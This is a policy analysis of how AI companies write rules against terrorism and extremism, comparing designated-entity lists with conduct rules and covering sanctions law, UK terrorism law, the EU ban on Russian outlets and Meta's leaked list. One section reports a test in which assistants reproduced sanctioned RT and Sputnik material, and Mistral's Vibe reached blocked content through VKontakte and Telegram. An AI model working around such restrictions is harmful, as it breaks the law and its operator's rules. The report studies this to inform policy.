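# Designated-entity lists and conduct-based standards in AI assistant policy

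## Two kinds of rule and how AI companies use them

AI companies forbid people to use their assistants on behalf of terrorists, hate groups and criminal organisations. A company can write this rule as a list of banned organisations and people, which it either keeps itself or borrows, or as a description of the acts its assistant will not help anyone carry out. Social media companies have used lists since the 2010s, and most of the evidence about how such lists work comes from those companies. The makers of newer products, AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have mostly written rules about acts.

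Microsoft relies partly on a list of names. Its *Policies*, which govern its consumer services, forbid users to glorify or promote violent extremists, recruit for them, or encourage or assist their activities. To identify terrorists, Microsoft uses the UN Security Council's Consolidated List, which names the people and organisations under Council sanctions. The rules apply whether a user or a generative AI application made the content.

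The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbids users to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism or terrorism. It also forbids them to "provide material support for organizations or individuals associated with" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. The policy does not name any of these organizations or individuals.

A *designated entity* is an organisation or person that a government, an international body or a company has formally named as subject to restriction. An *entity list* is a list of designated entities whose names trigger a restriction. A *conduct rule* applies because of what a person is doing or asking for, regardless of who the request mentions. A *hybrid rule* either requires both a listed name and a described act, or treats the name as one piece of evidence about the act.

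Suppose a student asks an assistant for a timeline of attacks by Islamic State, which is on the UN list. A second user wants a recruitment poster for Islamic State, and a third wants one for a militia that formed last month, is planning attacks and appears on no list. A company that strictly applies an entity list will block both Islamic State requests and allow the militia poster. A conduct rule against recruiting for violent groups would block both posters and allow the timeline. A rule that blocks a request only if it involves both a listed name and a forbidden act would block only the Islamic State poster. A looser hybrid, in which a listed name is a reason for closer review, matters when a request is ambiguous. For example, a flyer for a "youth meeting" seems harmless, but the host's name may be a good reason to examine the request more closely.

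By these definitions Microsoft has a hybrid rule. Users break it by promoting or helping a listed group, but not by just mentioning one. The rule also reaches beyond the list, because Microsoft counts people who "embrace an ideology of violence or violent hatred towards another group" as violent extremists, and no register of those people exists. The list doesn't suit this purpose well, because the Security Council uses it for all its sanctions, including those against North Korea's weapons programmes. Someone at Microsoft still has to decide which of the listed names are terrorists.

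### Who decides which organisations count

Anthropic's ban on promoting terrorism is clearly a conduct rule. Its ban on material support is harder to classify because a violation depends on who receives the help. Anthropic describes the recipients only as "associated with" terrorism.

Governments disagree about which groups are terrorist. The United States lists the whole of Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and armed movement, as a terrorist organisation. The European Union lists only its military wing, and the Security Council lists neither. If a user in Beirut asks Claude to tidy up a grant application for a clinic that the party runs, the user is doing ordinary office work on one view and supporting terrorists on another. A government or Anthropic's staff can choose between those views, or in practice the choice is left to the model at the moment of the request. A model learns how to describe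 armed groups largely from news reports and official statements. Where the policy gives no answer, the model's responses will therefore probably follow whichever governments and newspapers dominate the training data, which would amount to an unwritten list that nobody can inspect.

Governments publish lists of terrorist organisations, but few publish anything comparable for groups that are hateful without being violent. A policy writer looking for an official list to help apply a term like "hateful behavior" would often find none.

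The wording used to be broader in another respect. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June 2024, barred users from making content that would "depict support for" the same organisations and individuals. Read literally, that clause covered a novelist who writes a crowd cheering a militia and a reporter who describes a real one. The present clause covers giving support, which neither writer does. Anthropic still forbids promoting terrorism, so the change creates no obvious loophole for propagandists. The new wording uses the term "material support" from American criminal law, where one of the material support offences depends on a government list, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether it means the term in that sense. Both versions use the words "associated with", so the change narrows the prohibited act without changing which organisations and individuals are covered.

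### The other companies' wording

OpenAI's rule is the shortest. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit anyone from using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". The clause has not changed since OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). It has no verb, so a reader cannot tell whether it covers praising an attack or only planning one.

OpenAI gives more detail in a separate document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The usage policies give OpenAI grounds for banning a customer, while the Spec sets out what the model should refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company never to let its models facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi highlights the 2025 Spec's rule against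 contributing to "extremist agendas that promote violence". These rules all describe conduct, though "extremist" leaves some room for argument about whose agenda is meant.

Google also has separate rules for users and for the model. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate or distribute content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism", though exceptions may be made for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover what the assistant should avoid producing. They do not use the word "terrorism" but list acts, such as calls to attack, injure or kill people and guides for building weapons. Of the texts compared here, the Gemini guidelines depend least on anyone's opinion of a particular group.

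Meta's terms for its AI products follow the same pattern. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy*, users of its Llama 3 models agree not to promote, plan, incite or otherwise further "violence or terrorism", and Meta (2026) applies similar wording to developers who build for its AI glasses. By contrast, Futurism reports that the rules for Meta's AI Studio, where people create their own chatbots, ban known terrorists, mass murderers and hate groups as characters. This is close to an entity rule, because it depends on who the chatbot is supposed to be rather than what it says. Futurism was writing about Hitler chatbots that had appeared on Meta's platforms, although Meta claims to review every bot before it goes live. Hitler's name is so easy to recognise that the choice of names can hardly explain the failure, and an entity rule still depends on someone checking each bot carefully.

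The company that makes Grok began as xAI, changed its name to SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026), and now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (SpaceXSI, 2026) prohibits critically harming human life or promoting such harm, "including pro-terrorist activities". "Pro-terrorist" could cover anything from running a fundraiser to writing a sympathetic essay, and the company gives no test for who is a terrorist.

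Microsoft's separate rules for business customers also belong in this group. Its code of conduct for enterprise AI services (version 2.0, April 2025) bars content that praises or supports "a terrorist organization", but omits the reference to the UN list. It also bars content that "depicts an act of terrorism". The consumer rules make exceptions for news, education and research, while the business code makes one only for building and testing safety systems. A textbook publisher that used Microsoft's AI to draft a chapter on the attacks of 11 September 2001 would seem to break the code as written. Microsoft presumably does not enforce it that way, but customers have only the text to guide them.

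| Policy | What it prohibits | Who decides which groups count | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer services | Promoting, glorifying or helping violent extremists | The UN list for terrorists; Microsoft for other extremists | Hybrid for listed groups, conduct for the rest |
| Microsoft, business AI services | Praise, support, aid or recruitment for a terrorist organisation; depicting a terrorist act | Not stated | Conduct, with the groups undefined |
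| Anthropic, promotion clause | Inciting, facilitating or promoting terrorism | No group involved | Conduct |
| Anthropic, support clause | Material support for those "associated with" terrorism | Not stated | Conduct, with the groups undefined |
| OpenAI | Use for terrorism or violence | No group involved | Conduct |
| Google | Content that facilitates terrorism | No group involved | Conduct |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Promoting, planning or inciting violence or terrorism | No group involved | Conduct |
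| Meta, AI Studio, as Futurism reports it | Chatbots of known terrorists, mass murderers and hate groups | Meta, when it reviews a bot | Entity rule without a stated list |
| SpaceXSI | "Pro-terrorist activities" | Not stated | Conduct, with the groups undefined |

Only Microsoft's consumer policy refers readers to a public list, though the other companies may also have lists. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions blocklists among the company's automated detection tools, along with classifiers and systems that match known files, but does not describe what the blocklists contain. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context before OpenAI decides whether a user broke its rules. If any of the blocklists name groups, OpenAI is using the looser kind of hybrid behind a published conduct rule.

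### Meta's platform policy

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides the fullest record of an entity list in use. Its Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy bars listed groups and people from its platforms and limits what everyone else may say about them. Meta (2024) links the policy to some of the most serious threats to safety. When California required platforms to report their rules on extremism, Meta cited this policy in its filing.

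The ban on presence is purely an entity-list rule. A listed organisation may not have an account, page or group, even to post harmless content. Meta writes the list itself, drawing in part on US government designations, and keeps it confidential, although a copy leaked in 2021.

Meta sorts the listed entities into tiers by how serious it judges their real-world harm to be. Terrorist, hate and major criminal organisations are in the top tier, and Meta limits what users can say about them most strictly. Armed groups that mainly fight states and do not target civilians are in a lower tier, and users can discuss them more freely.

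For ordinary users, the policy works as a hybrid rule. They may name a top-tier group, but they may not glorify it (Meta's older word was "praise"), support it or speak as its representative. Support includes *channelling*, Meta's term for passing on a listed entity's official communications. Meta makes exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

Meta removes posts that break these limits and can also issue a strike against the user's account. As strikes build up, Meta takes away features such as posting or live video for longer and longer periods, and it can eventually disable the account. It can skip the earlier steps for the worst violations. A moderator's mistake about one sentence can therefore lead to a user losing features or the whole account.

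Meta combines its list with rules that apply to anyone. Its index of standards includes separate rules on violence and incitement, coordinating harm, and hateful conduct. A user who posts a plan for an attack breaks the incitement rule whether or not a listed group is behind it. The list lets Meta also act on posts that contain no threat, such as an admiring obituary of a militant commander. The list's value depends largely on how much harm those posts do.

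### The Oversight Board and the three-part test

Much of what outsiders know about the policy comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust but which makes its decisions independently. The Board reviews individual content decisions, choosing among cases that users or Meta send it. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post in question unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may decline but must respond to publicly.

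Besides Meta's own rules, the Board applies a test from international human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict expression only under certain conditions, and the Board holds Meta to the same conditions because Meta has committed itself to UN principles on business and human rights. This *three-part test* requires that a limit on speech be:

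- clear and accessible, so that people can know the rule and adjust what they say;
- in service of a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights or public order;
- necessary and proportionate, which means that no milder measure would achieve the aim and that the cost to speech is not excessive.

The legitimacy of preventing terrorist violence is not in serious dispute, so the arguments are about whether the rules are clear and proportionate. A confidential list is unclear to users because they cannot read it, however exact it is. Users can read a rule that covers anyone "associated with" a group, but may still not know whom it includes. On proportionality, a company that blocks every mention of a name will find it hard to show that no milder measure would have worked.

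The test was made for governments and needs some adjustment for companies, because a user can try another assistant if one refuses, while someone silenced by a state has no alternative. This difference matters much less if the main assistants all use the same list of designated entities.

### Three measures for judging a rule

This report compares the two kinds of rule on three measures, because a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

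*Accuracy* has two components. *Precision* is the share of restricted items that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful items that the rule restricts. Suppose a company blocks every answer that contains a certain group's name, and in a month this stops 1,000 answers, of which 50 would have helped the group. Precision is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. If the assistant also gave 150 harmful answers to people who used a nickname for the group or no name at all, recall is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. The software matched the name correctly every time. Better matching will not remove these errors, because they occur when an answer names the group without helping it or helps the group without naming it.

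Conduct rules are prone to a different error, because a person or model has to judge whether a request amounts to recruitment or research, and two careful judges may disagree. A company can quickly check whether its software caught a listed name, but it needs some agreement on the right answer before it can check whether it judged an act correctly.

*Contestability* is an affected person's ability to learn of a decision and challenge it. That person may be a user whose request the assistant declined or a member of a listed organisation, and a procedure that serves the user may be useless to the organisation. Complaint figures can be hard to interpret. Microsoft (2024) reports under the EU's terrorist content regulation that in 2023 it closed 21 complaints from people who wanted material restored in the European Union, and restored nothing. The count is equally consistent with all 21 removals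 being right and with reviewers being reluctant to overturn their colleagues. It also leaves out anyone who never learned that they could complain.

*Political legitimacy* concerns who had the authority to decide, and for whom. The Security Council has a better claim than most to speak for the world's states, but they gave it authority over sanctions, not over what a chatbot may write. The American government answers to American voters and courts, but when an AI company adopts its designations, they also govern the answers that people get in Karachi or Beirut. A company that makes its own list answers to its owners. Conduct rules avoid part of this difficulty, because a ban on helping anyone to bomb a market requires no view about whose cause is just. But somebody still has to decide whether sabotage by a resistance movement is terrorism, and people will disagree about that along much the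 same lines as they disagree about which groups to list.

Improving a list on one measure can worsen it on another. The broad agreement needed to add a group to the UN list makes the list more legitimate but also lowers its recall. The Security Council's permanent members can each veto a resolution, and its sanctions committees normally work by consensus, so the list leaves out many groups that one power or another protects or does not care about.

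### How an assistant's answer differs from a post

Almost all the evidence about entity lists concerns posts on platforms, so a policy writer who borrows from the platforms has to allow for the ways an assistant's answer differs from a post.

Much of the case against posts that glorify a terrorist group rests on what their audience might do. That concern doesn't arise when a user asks an assistant for a sympathetic account of an insurgency and reads it alone. It returns if the user copies the answer elsewhere or asks for five hundred variations. Privacy also prevents strangers from checking how a company enforces its rules, as they can with public posts by reporting them or complaining when they disappear. OpenAI says most of its enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, so researchers have no public record of refusals to study and must test the assistants themselves.

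Platforms find a good deal of terrorist material by matching it against copies they already hold. Microsoft describes software that computes a signature, or hash, for an image or video and compares it with the signatures of known terrorist content. This works poorly for an assistant's answers, which are composed on request, and Google notes that language models are always producing new and different responses. A name is one of the few fixed things left to match, which may explain some of the appeal of name filters for assistants. But an assistant has evidence that a moderator looking at a single post usually lacks. It can see the request and the earlier conversation, and it can ask what the user wants the material for. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. These differences make a conduct rule more practical for an assistant than for a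 platform with billions of posts to sort.

The most consequential difference is that an AI company can reshape an answer. A platform can put a warning on a post or show it to fewer people, but it cannot rewrite it, so hard cases tend to end in a choice between keeping the post and removing it. An assistant can explain why a bombing happened, who carried it out and how the public reacted, and leave out how the bomb worked. When people ask about violence for historical or educational reasons, OpenAI says it aims for its model to discuss the subject and omit operational detail. Under the three-part test, this option weakens the case for refusing outright because a name appeared.

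Reshaping an answer is harder to contest than removing a post, though. The author of a removed post can see that it is gone, but a user who gets a history of Hezbollah that omits the party's own statements may think it is complete and so see no reason to appeal.

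## Separating what the law requires from what a company chooses

An AI company that writes only conduct rules will still have to work with some lists, because governments impose them. These legal duties fall into three groups, according to what triggers them. Sanctions laws forbid companies to deal with listed parties, so they depend on who the customer is. Terrorism laws forbid people to assist listed groups, so they depend on who receives the help. The European Union also forbids the distribution of material from certain Russian news outlets, a ban that depends on where the material came from. Legislators wrote these laws before AI assistants were in common use, so it is often unclear how they apply to an assistant's answers.

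### Dealing with a listed party

In the United States, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze the property of the people and organisations involved. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, lists them. Without a licence from OFAC, American companies may not provide money, goods or services to a listed party or for its benefit. The ban also covers any business that is at least half owned by listed parties, even if the business itself is not listed. OFAC can fine a company that did not know who its customer was, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the company acted wilfully.

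An AI provider therefore has to keep listed people and organisations from holding accounts, and cannot take their subscription fees. The law is less clear about how hard a provider must look for them. OFAC recommends checks that fit a company's risks but does not prescribe a method. A free user may supply only an email address, and even when a provider has a name, exact matching can miss a listed party. Apple paid $466,912 in 2019 to settle OFAC's claims that it had hosted apps for a listed Slovenian developer. Apple's screening software had not matched "SIS DOO", the name in its records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the government's list.

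Congress has barred the president from using sanctions under the 1977 Act to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. OFAC reads this exemption as covering only works that already exist. On that reading, an American bookseller can send a listed person a finished book, but an American ghostwriter cannot write a new one for that person. An assistant writes nearly all its answers on request, so the exemption may not protect those it gives to a listed user. A provider normally needs no exemption to answer an unlisted user's questions about a listed party, because it is providing the service to the user.

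### Assisting a listed group

A 1996 federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation that the Secretary of State has designated. Designated groups now include drug cartels, though that extension is disputed. Support covers almost any service, including training and expert advice, and the only goods Congress exempted are medicine and religious materials. The supporter must know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism, but does not have to want an attack. This is a hybrid rule, because the offence requires both a listed group and an act of support. A companion offence, created in 1994, punishes help with particular terrorist crimes whoever commits them, so it is a conduct rule.

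The statute partly settles the case of the Beirut clinic and its grant application. If the clinic is part of Hezbollah and an American provider knows it, editing the application is probably a service to a designated group, and the clinic's good works would not be a defence.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could make it a crime to teach members of a designated group how to settle disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition the UN for relief. An American human rights group and others had wanted to teach these skills to members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. But the statute covers advocacy only when a person carries it out under the group's direction or in coordination with it, so the plaintiffs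 could still argue independently for the PKK's cause. Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have required proof that the speakers knew or intended that their help would further terrorism.

The ruling distinguishes between requests to an AI assistant that can look almost identical. A user who wants help with an opinion article in favour of Kurdish autonomy, or even of the PKK, is an independent advocate, while one who says the PKK has asked for a submission to the UN and wants it drafted is seeking help for the group itself. The statute also distinguishes specific skills and specialised knowledge from general knowledge, so a short account of how UN petitions work might be lawful even for a PKK member. An assistant can move from general explanation to tailored advice within a few messages, and no ruling has established where the legal limit lies.

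*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) bears on how much a company must know about terrorists' use of its services to be liable for an attack. An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms, recommended its posts and did too little to remove them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered Islamic State the same services as everyone else, their algorithms had treated its posts like any others, and the family had shown no close link between those services and the attack. Liability required conscious and culpable participation, and general awareness that terrorists used the platforms was not enough.

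AI companies should be careful about relying on this ruling. *Taamneh* was a civil suit over one attack, while the criminal statute punishes knowing support for a group even if no attack follows. The Court also emphasized that the platforms had been passive, whereas an assistant that drafts a recruitment leaflet is actively helping. It is an open question whether a company "knows" something that a user has told only its software. But the company would struggle to claim ignorance if an employee had read a flagged conversation and left the account open.

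### Britain's restrictions on supportive speech

British law criminalises some of the independent advocacy that *Holder* leaves legal. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary can proscribe, or ban, an organisation that is concerned in terrorism. It is then an offence to invite support for the organisation, even if that support is not money or practical help. In 2016 the Court of Appeal held, in the case of the preacher Anjem Choudary, that inviting people to approve of a group can be enough, but merely expressing one's own belief was not. In 2019 Parliament also made it an offence to express an opinion that supports a proscribed organisation while being reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. Both offences carry up to 14 years in prison.

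An American who publishes an article praising Hamas, without any contact with the group, does not commit the material-support offence, but publishing the same article in London might well be a crime. The British offences still depend on whether the words express or encourage support for the group, so a neutral history of Hamas or a report on its finances is lawful.

The law is fairly settled for users. Someone who hands out a leaflet inviting support for a proscribed group is in the same legal position whether they wrote it themselves or had an assistant write it. The legal position of the chatbot and its maker is less settled. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, tested chatbots on the Character.AI service, one of which professed devotion to Islamic State. He wrote in January 2024 that only human beings can commit terrorism offences and that it was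 hard to identify a person legally responsible for what the chatbot had said.

The Online Safety Act 2023 also requires some online services to deal with illegal content, including terrorist content. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web and services where users share chatbots or chatbot output with one another. This left out chatbots that offer neither web search nor sharing between users, and in February 2026 the government said it would close that gap.

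### Distributing a listed outlet's material

The European Union's ban on Russian outlets applies to material because of who produced it. Since March 2022 it has been unlawful for operators "to broadcast or to enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" anything by the outlets on an official list, which began with RT and Sputnik. The Council of the EU considers these outlets to be instruments of Russian war propaganda. The ban covers "any content", including items that are true or unrelated to Ukraine. *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*, published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, records that a ban on eight more outlets took effect in April 2025.

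EU judges have read the ban broadly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) concerned three people in Germany who had allegedly posted RT videos on a free blog on four occasions. Readers had donated about €60,000 to the site. German law punishes such a breach with three months to five years in prison, and the German court asked whether unpaid bloggers counted as "operators". The Court of Justice held in July that the term covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, whether or not they do it as a business.

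Until then the Commission had advised that only people engaged in commercial or professional activity were operators. The sanctions barrister Maya Lester explains in Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) that the Court found this advice too narrow and not legally binding. The Court also refused to exempt short broadcasts, because people could then evade the ban by publishing the material in fragments.

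Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested whether assistants respect the ban. In June and August 2026, its researchers in France asked them for material from six banned outlets, including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that RSF tested six assistants. Aristegui Noticias' *Chatbots de IA sortean sanciones de la UE a medios rusos* (2026) lists a seventh, Mira, but gives no result for it.

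ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied most readily. They produced full reviews of the international news with headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Euronews reports that the assistants wrote some of these summaries after coming across web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

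Google's Gemini at first declined to give links because of the sanctions but offered a summary. In a later conversation, it complied without objection. Vibe, from the French company Mistral, could not open the sites of RT, Sputnik or RIA Novosti, but it then found Sputnik material on the Russian social network VKontakte and an application that retrieved RT's posts from Telegram. Only Meta AI refused throughout. Aristegui Noticias reports that Meta AI cited the European sanctions.

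RSF called Meta AI's refusals proof that a chatbot can comply, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026). The refusals do show that a provider can get its assistant to recognise the outlets and decline. Meta AI was excellent at refusing the requests it should have refused in this test, but the published accounts do not report whether it would also have refused legitimate ones, such as a teacher's request for help rebutting an RT story. Vibe's detours show that a list of blocked addresses achieves little when an assistant can look for copies elsewhere.

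The researchers asked for the banned outlets by name, so the test shows what assistants will fetch on request, not how often ordinary users come across the material. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied ordinary use by asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in five languages. Almost one-fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions. Some chatbots had trouble recognising such material when other websites republished it.

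OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at the evidence. RSF wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is failing to prevent systemic disinformation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, and to open infringement proceedings over the other assistants. The complaint about OpenAI has a timing problem because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August, after the tests, although the ban on the outlets themselves was in force throughout. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks from illegal content (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*), and the company has four months to comply. After that it could face fines of up to 6 percent of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety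 regime* (2026).

### Whether a summary is distribution

An assistant asked what RT is reporting today may give links, quotations or a paraphrase, and the ban may treat these differently. The closest thing to official guidance is the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Commission interprets broadcasting as distributing any type of content, including short extracts and news items, to an audience by any means. It says the ban covers search engines, but it does not mention chatbots.

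On this interpretation, the ban probably covers links and long quotations. An assistant that supplies them does what a search engine does, and the Court's concern about fragments applies directly to a page of excerpts. A provider would have a weak defence in saying that it is answering one person in private and not addressing the public, because a page of search results also goes to one person at a time and the provider offers the same service to everyone.

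A paraphrase is harder to classify. The regulation forbids the distribution of content "by" the listed outlets, and an assistant that reports RT's claims in its own words has arguably written something new. But a faithful digest of the day's RT stories gives the reader most of what the EU wanted to keep out, and the Court interprets the ban in light of that purpose. The European Commission allows journalists to use extracts objectively, to illustrate the kind of information the outlets put out. A provider would have a good case for the same treatment if its assistant named RT as the source, mentioned the sanctions and set RT's claims beside other reporting. However, the provider cannot treat this allowance as a guarantee, because it comes from the same guidance that the Court declined to follow on the meaning of "operator".

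On this view, Gemini's first response, a summary without links, may have been lawful, although RSF was right to object to the later one. A company that wants to comply with the ban without refusing every question could let its assistant describe and analyse the listed outlets' material but not reproduce or link to it. No court has approved this distinction, and a cautious lawyer might still advise refusing to provide plain summaries.

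Responsibility is also unclear when one company makes the model and another builds a product on it. After the think tank Demos found models citing a sanctioned outlet, Mistral pointed out that the study had tested raw models, not its finished assistant, and that raw models leave the prompts and settings to the user. OpenAI replied that its model was retired and had been available only to developers, as Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports. These are fair criticisms of the study, but the ban also covers those who "enable" or "facilitate" a broadcast, and a court could apply those words to the company that made the model as well as the one that built the product.

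### Complying with more than the law demands

Companies sometimes go further than a sanctions list requires, and the American sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court show how hard it can be to tell when they have. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the Court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel, and the first person listed was its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", and that it had never suspended its services to the Court itself. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States listed in August, told *Le Monde* he had lost accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France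 within hours.

In September 2025 the United States listed three Palestinian human rights organisations, Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, for helping the Court investigate Israelis. YouTube, which Google owns, deleted their channels in early October. *The Intercept* reported that this removed more than 700 videos, including investigations of killings by Israeli forces. Google said only that it was committed to complying with sanctions and trade laws.

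The sanctions order forbids American companies to provide services to the people and groups on the list, and an email account, a hotel booking and a video channel are all services. The order could therefore reasonably be read as requiring companies to close the accounts. Microsoft took a narrower approach with the Court, cutting off a listed individual but still serving the Court itself, which was not on the list. Google's deletion of the videos is harder to justify as a legal necessity. The exemption for information protects finished works like these, and critics argued that showing them to the public broke no sanctions rule. Google could answer that running a channel for a listed group involves more than passing on its films, but it has not published legal reasoning that would let an outsider judge.

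The order's validity is also in dispute. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing it against two American human rights advocates who wanted to continue working with the prosecutor's office. The judge found that it probably restricted more of their speech than the First Amendment allows. The ruling applied only to the two advocates, so it did not protect Google or Microsoft.

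A company in this position has an incentive to cut off more than the law requires. OFAC can fine it for serving a listed party by mistake, but it faces no comparable penalty for dropping a lawful customer or erasing an archive. Guillou said that some European banks had closed accounts too, although the American order does not bind them directly. AI providers have the same incentive, and a person who loses an assistant account may also lose the documents and conversations in it. The legal reason for closing an account can also disappear, as when the United States revoked the terrorist designation of the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in July 2025. A provider that did not record why it closed an account may never reopen it.

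### Refusing a customer and refusing a subject

American sanctions may require an AI provider to deny Al-Haq an account. They do not stop the provider from answering a student who asks what Al-Haq found about a military operation, or a government lawyer who wants to rebut those findings. The same is true of questions about a designated terrorist group. *Holder* concerned help for the PKK, and a historian who asks about the PKK's origins is not obtaining help for it.

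A provider can meet most of its legal duties concerning listed customers by checking accounts and payments, without restricting what the assistant will talk about. Some laws do cover what an answer says, but mentioning a listed entity is not enough to break them. In Britain, they apply only if the words invite or encourage support for a proscribed group, and in the European Union, only if the words pass on a banned outlet's material. If an assistant refuses every question that mentions Hezbollah or RT, that restriction is the company's choice. The company should defend it as its own policy and not tell users that the law requires it.

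## Choosing whose names go on a list

An AI company that wants to restrict more entities by name than the law requires can copy names from lists kept by the United Nations or by one or more governments, take them from databases that academics, campaigners and private firms maintain, or write and apply its own criteria. In *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists*, Meserole and Byman (2019) say a global technology company needs a list that covers the whole world, keeps up with events almost as they happen, and is equally likely to include any group that meets the definition, whatever its ideology. They found no published list that met all these requirements.

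### What each source gains and loses

Although the United Nations has the broadest authority, its lists cover the least. Member states have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, mainly because they disagree about liberation movements. The Security Council's terrorism sanctions therefore concentrate on al-Qaeda, Islamic State, the Taliban and their associates. Even the longer Consolidated List, which Microsoft uses, leaves out the PKK and every white supremacist group.

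A single government can add a name without waiting for others to agree, and it has investigators and secret intelligence. The Security Council encourages states to keep their own lists. But Tech Against Terrorism's *UN Designation Report Country Analysis Paper* (2023) cites the UN human rights office's warning that vague definitions have led some states to violate basic freedoms. China, for example, has designated the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation that criticises the Communist Party. Democracies have more checks against listings like that. According to Meserole and Byman, they usually err by leaving groups off, because officials push a group through the slow listing process only when they have a political reason to.

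Combining several governments' lists does not remove the politics. Meserole and Byman compared the lists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which define terrorism in similar ways and share intelligence. Nearly half of the groups appeared on only one list, and just 11 appeared on all five. Only three far-right groups appeared on any list. A company that adopted every name on any list would cover more groups, but it would also take on every government's political disputes. If it adopted only the names on all five lists, it would have 11, and even those might be political choices. Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the PKK were on all five lists, while Abu Sayyaf, a Philippine group that had also carried out major attacks, was not. Meserole and Byman suspected that the enemies of the first three had simply lobbied better. A company could instead require a group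 to be on three of the five lists, but allies often copy one another, so three listings may reflect only one government's judgement.

Academic datasets are more even-handed but much slower. The most detailed one that Meserole and Byman found came out in 2019, and its data ended in 2016. Campaign groups such as the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) follow events closely, but mostly in one country, and they list people for extremist rhetoric as well as violence. Private firms sell databases that are broad and current, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

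A company that applies its own criteria can list any entity it pays to research. Meserole and Byman estimated that a suitable team would cost up to several million dollars a year. That was too much for most of the companies they were advising, but it is a small expense for the largest AI developers.

| Source of names | Coverage | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | A few jihadist networks, plus sanctions targets unconnected with terrorism | Broadest, but for sanctions only |
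| One government | Worldwide, but tilted towards its own adversaries | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Any of several governments | Wider, with every disputed listing included | Varies from name to name |
| All of several governments | A handful of groups | Stronger, though allies copy each other |
| Academic datasets | Worldwide and even-handed, but years behind | Expertise |
| Campaign groups | Current, but mostly national | Expertise in the service of a cause |
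| Private databases | Broad and current, but hard to check | The firm's reputation |
| The company's own criteria | Whatever it pays to research | The company's owners |

### The list that leaked in 2021

Meta combined several of these sources. The Intercept's *Revealed*, published in October 2021, reproduced a snapshot of the secret list kept by Meta, then called Facebook. The snapshot contained more than 4,000 people and groups in five categories: terrorism, hate, crime, violent non-state actors and militarized social movements.

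Terrorism entries made up 70 percent of Tier 1, the top tier, where users could not praise a listed name even for something peaceful. Most were Middle Eastern or South Asian. Nearly 1,000 were attributed to the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Global Terrorists, and many included passport and phone numbers from that list, so Meta had apparently copied them whole. Other entries came from private databases. The crime category was almost entirely American street gangs and Latin American drug cartels. Tier 2 included many factions in the Syrian civil war. Tier 3 included about 900 militia groups, mostly right-wing, American and white, which users could discuss freely.

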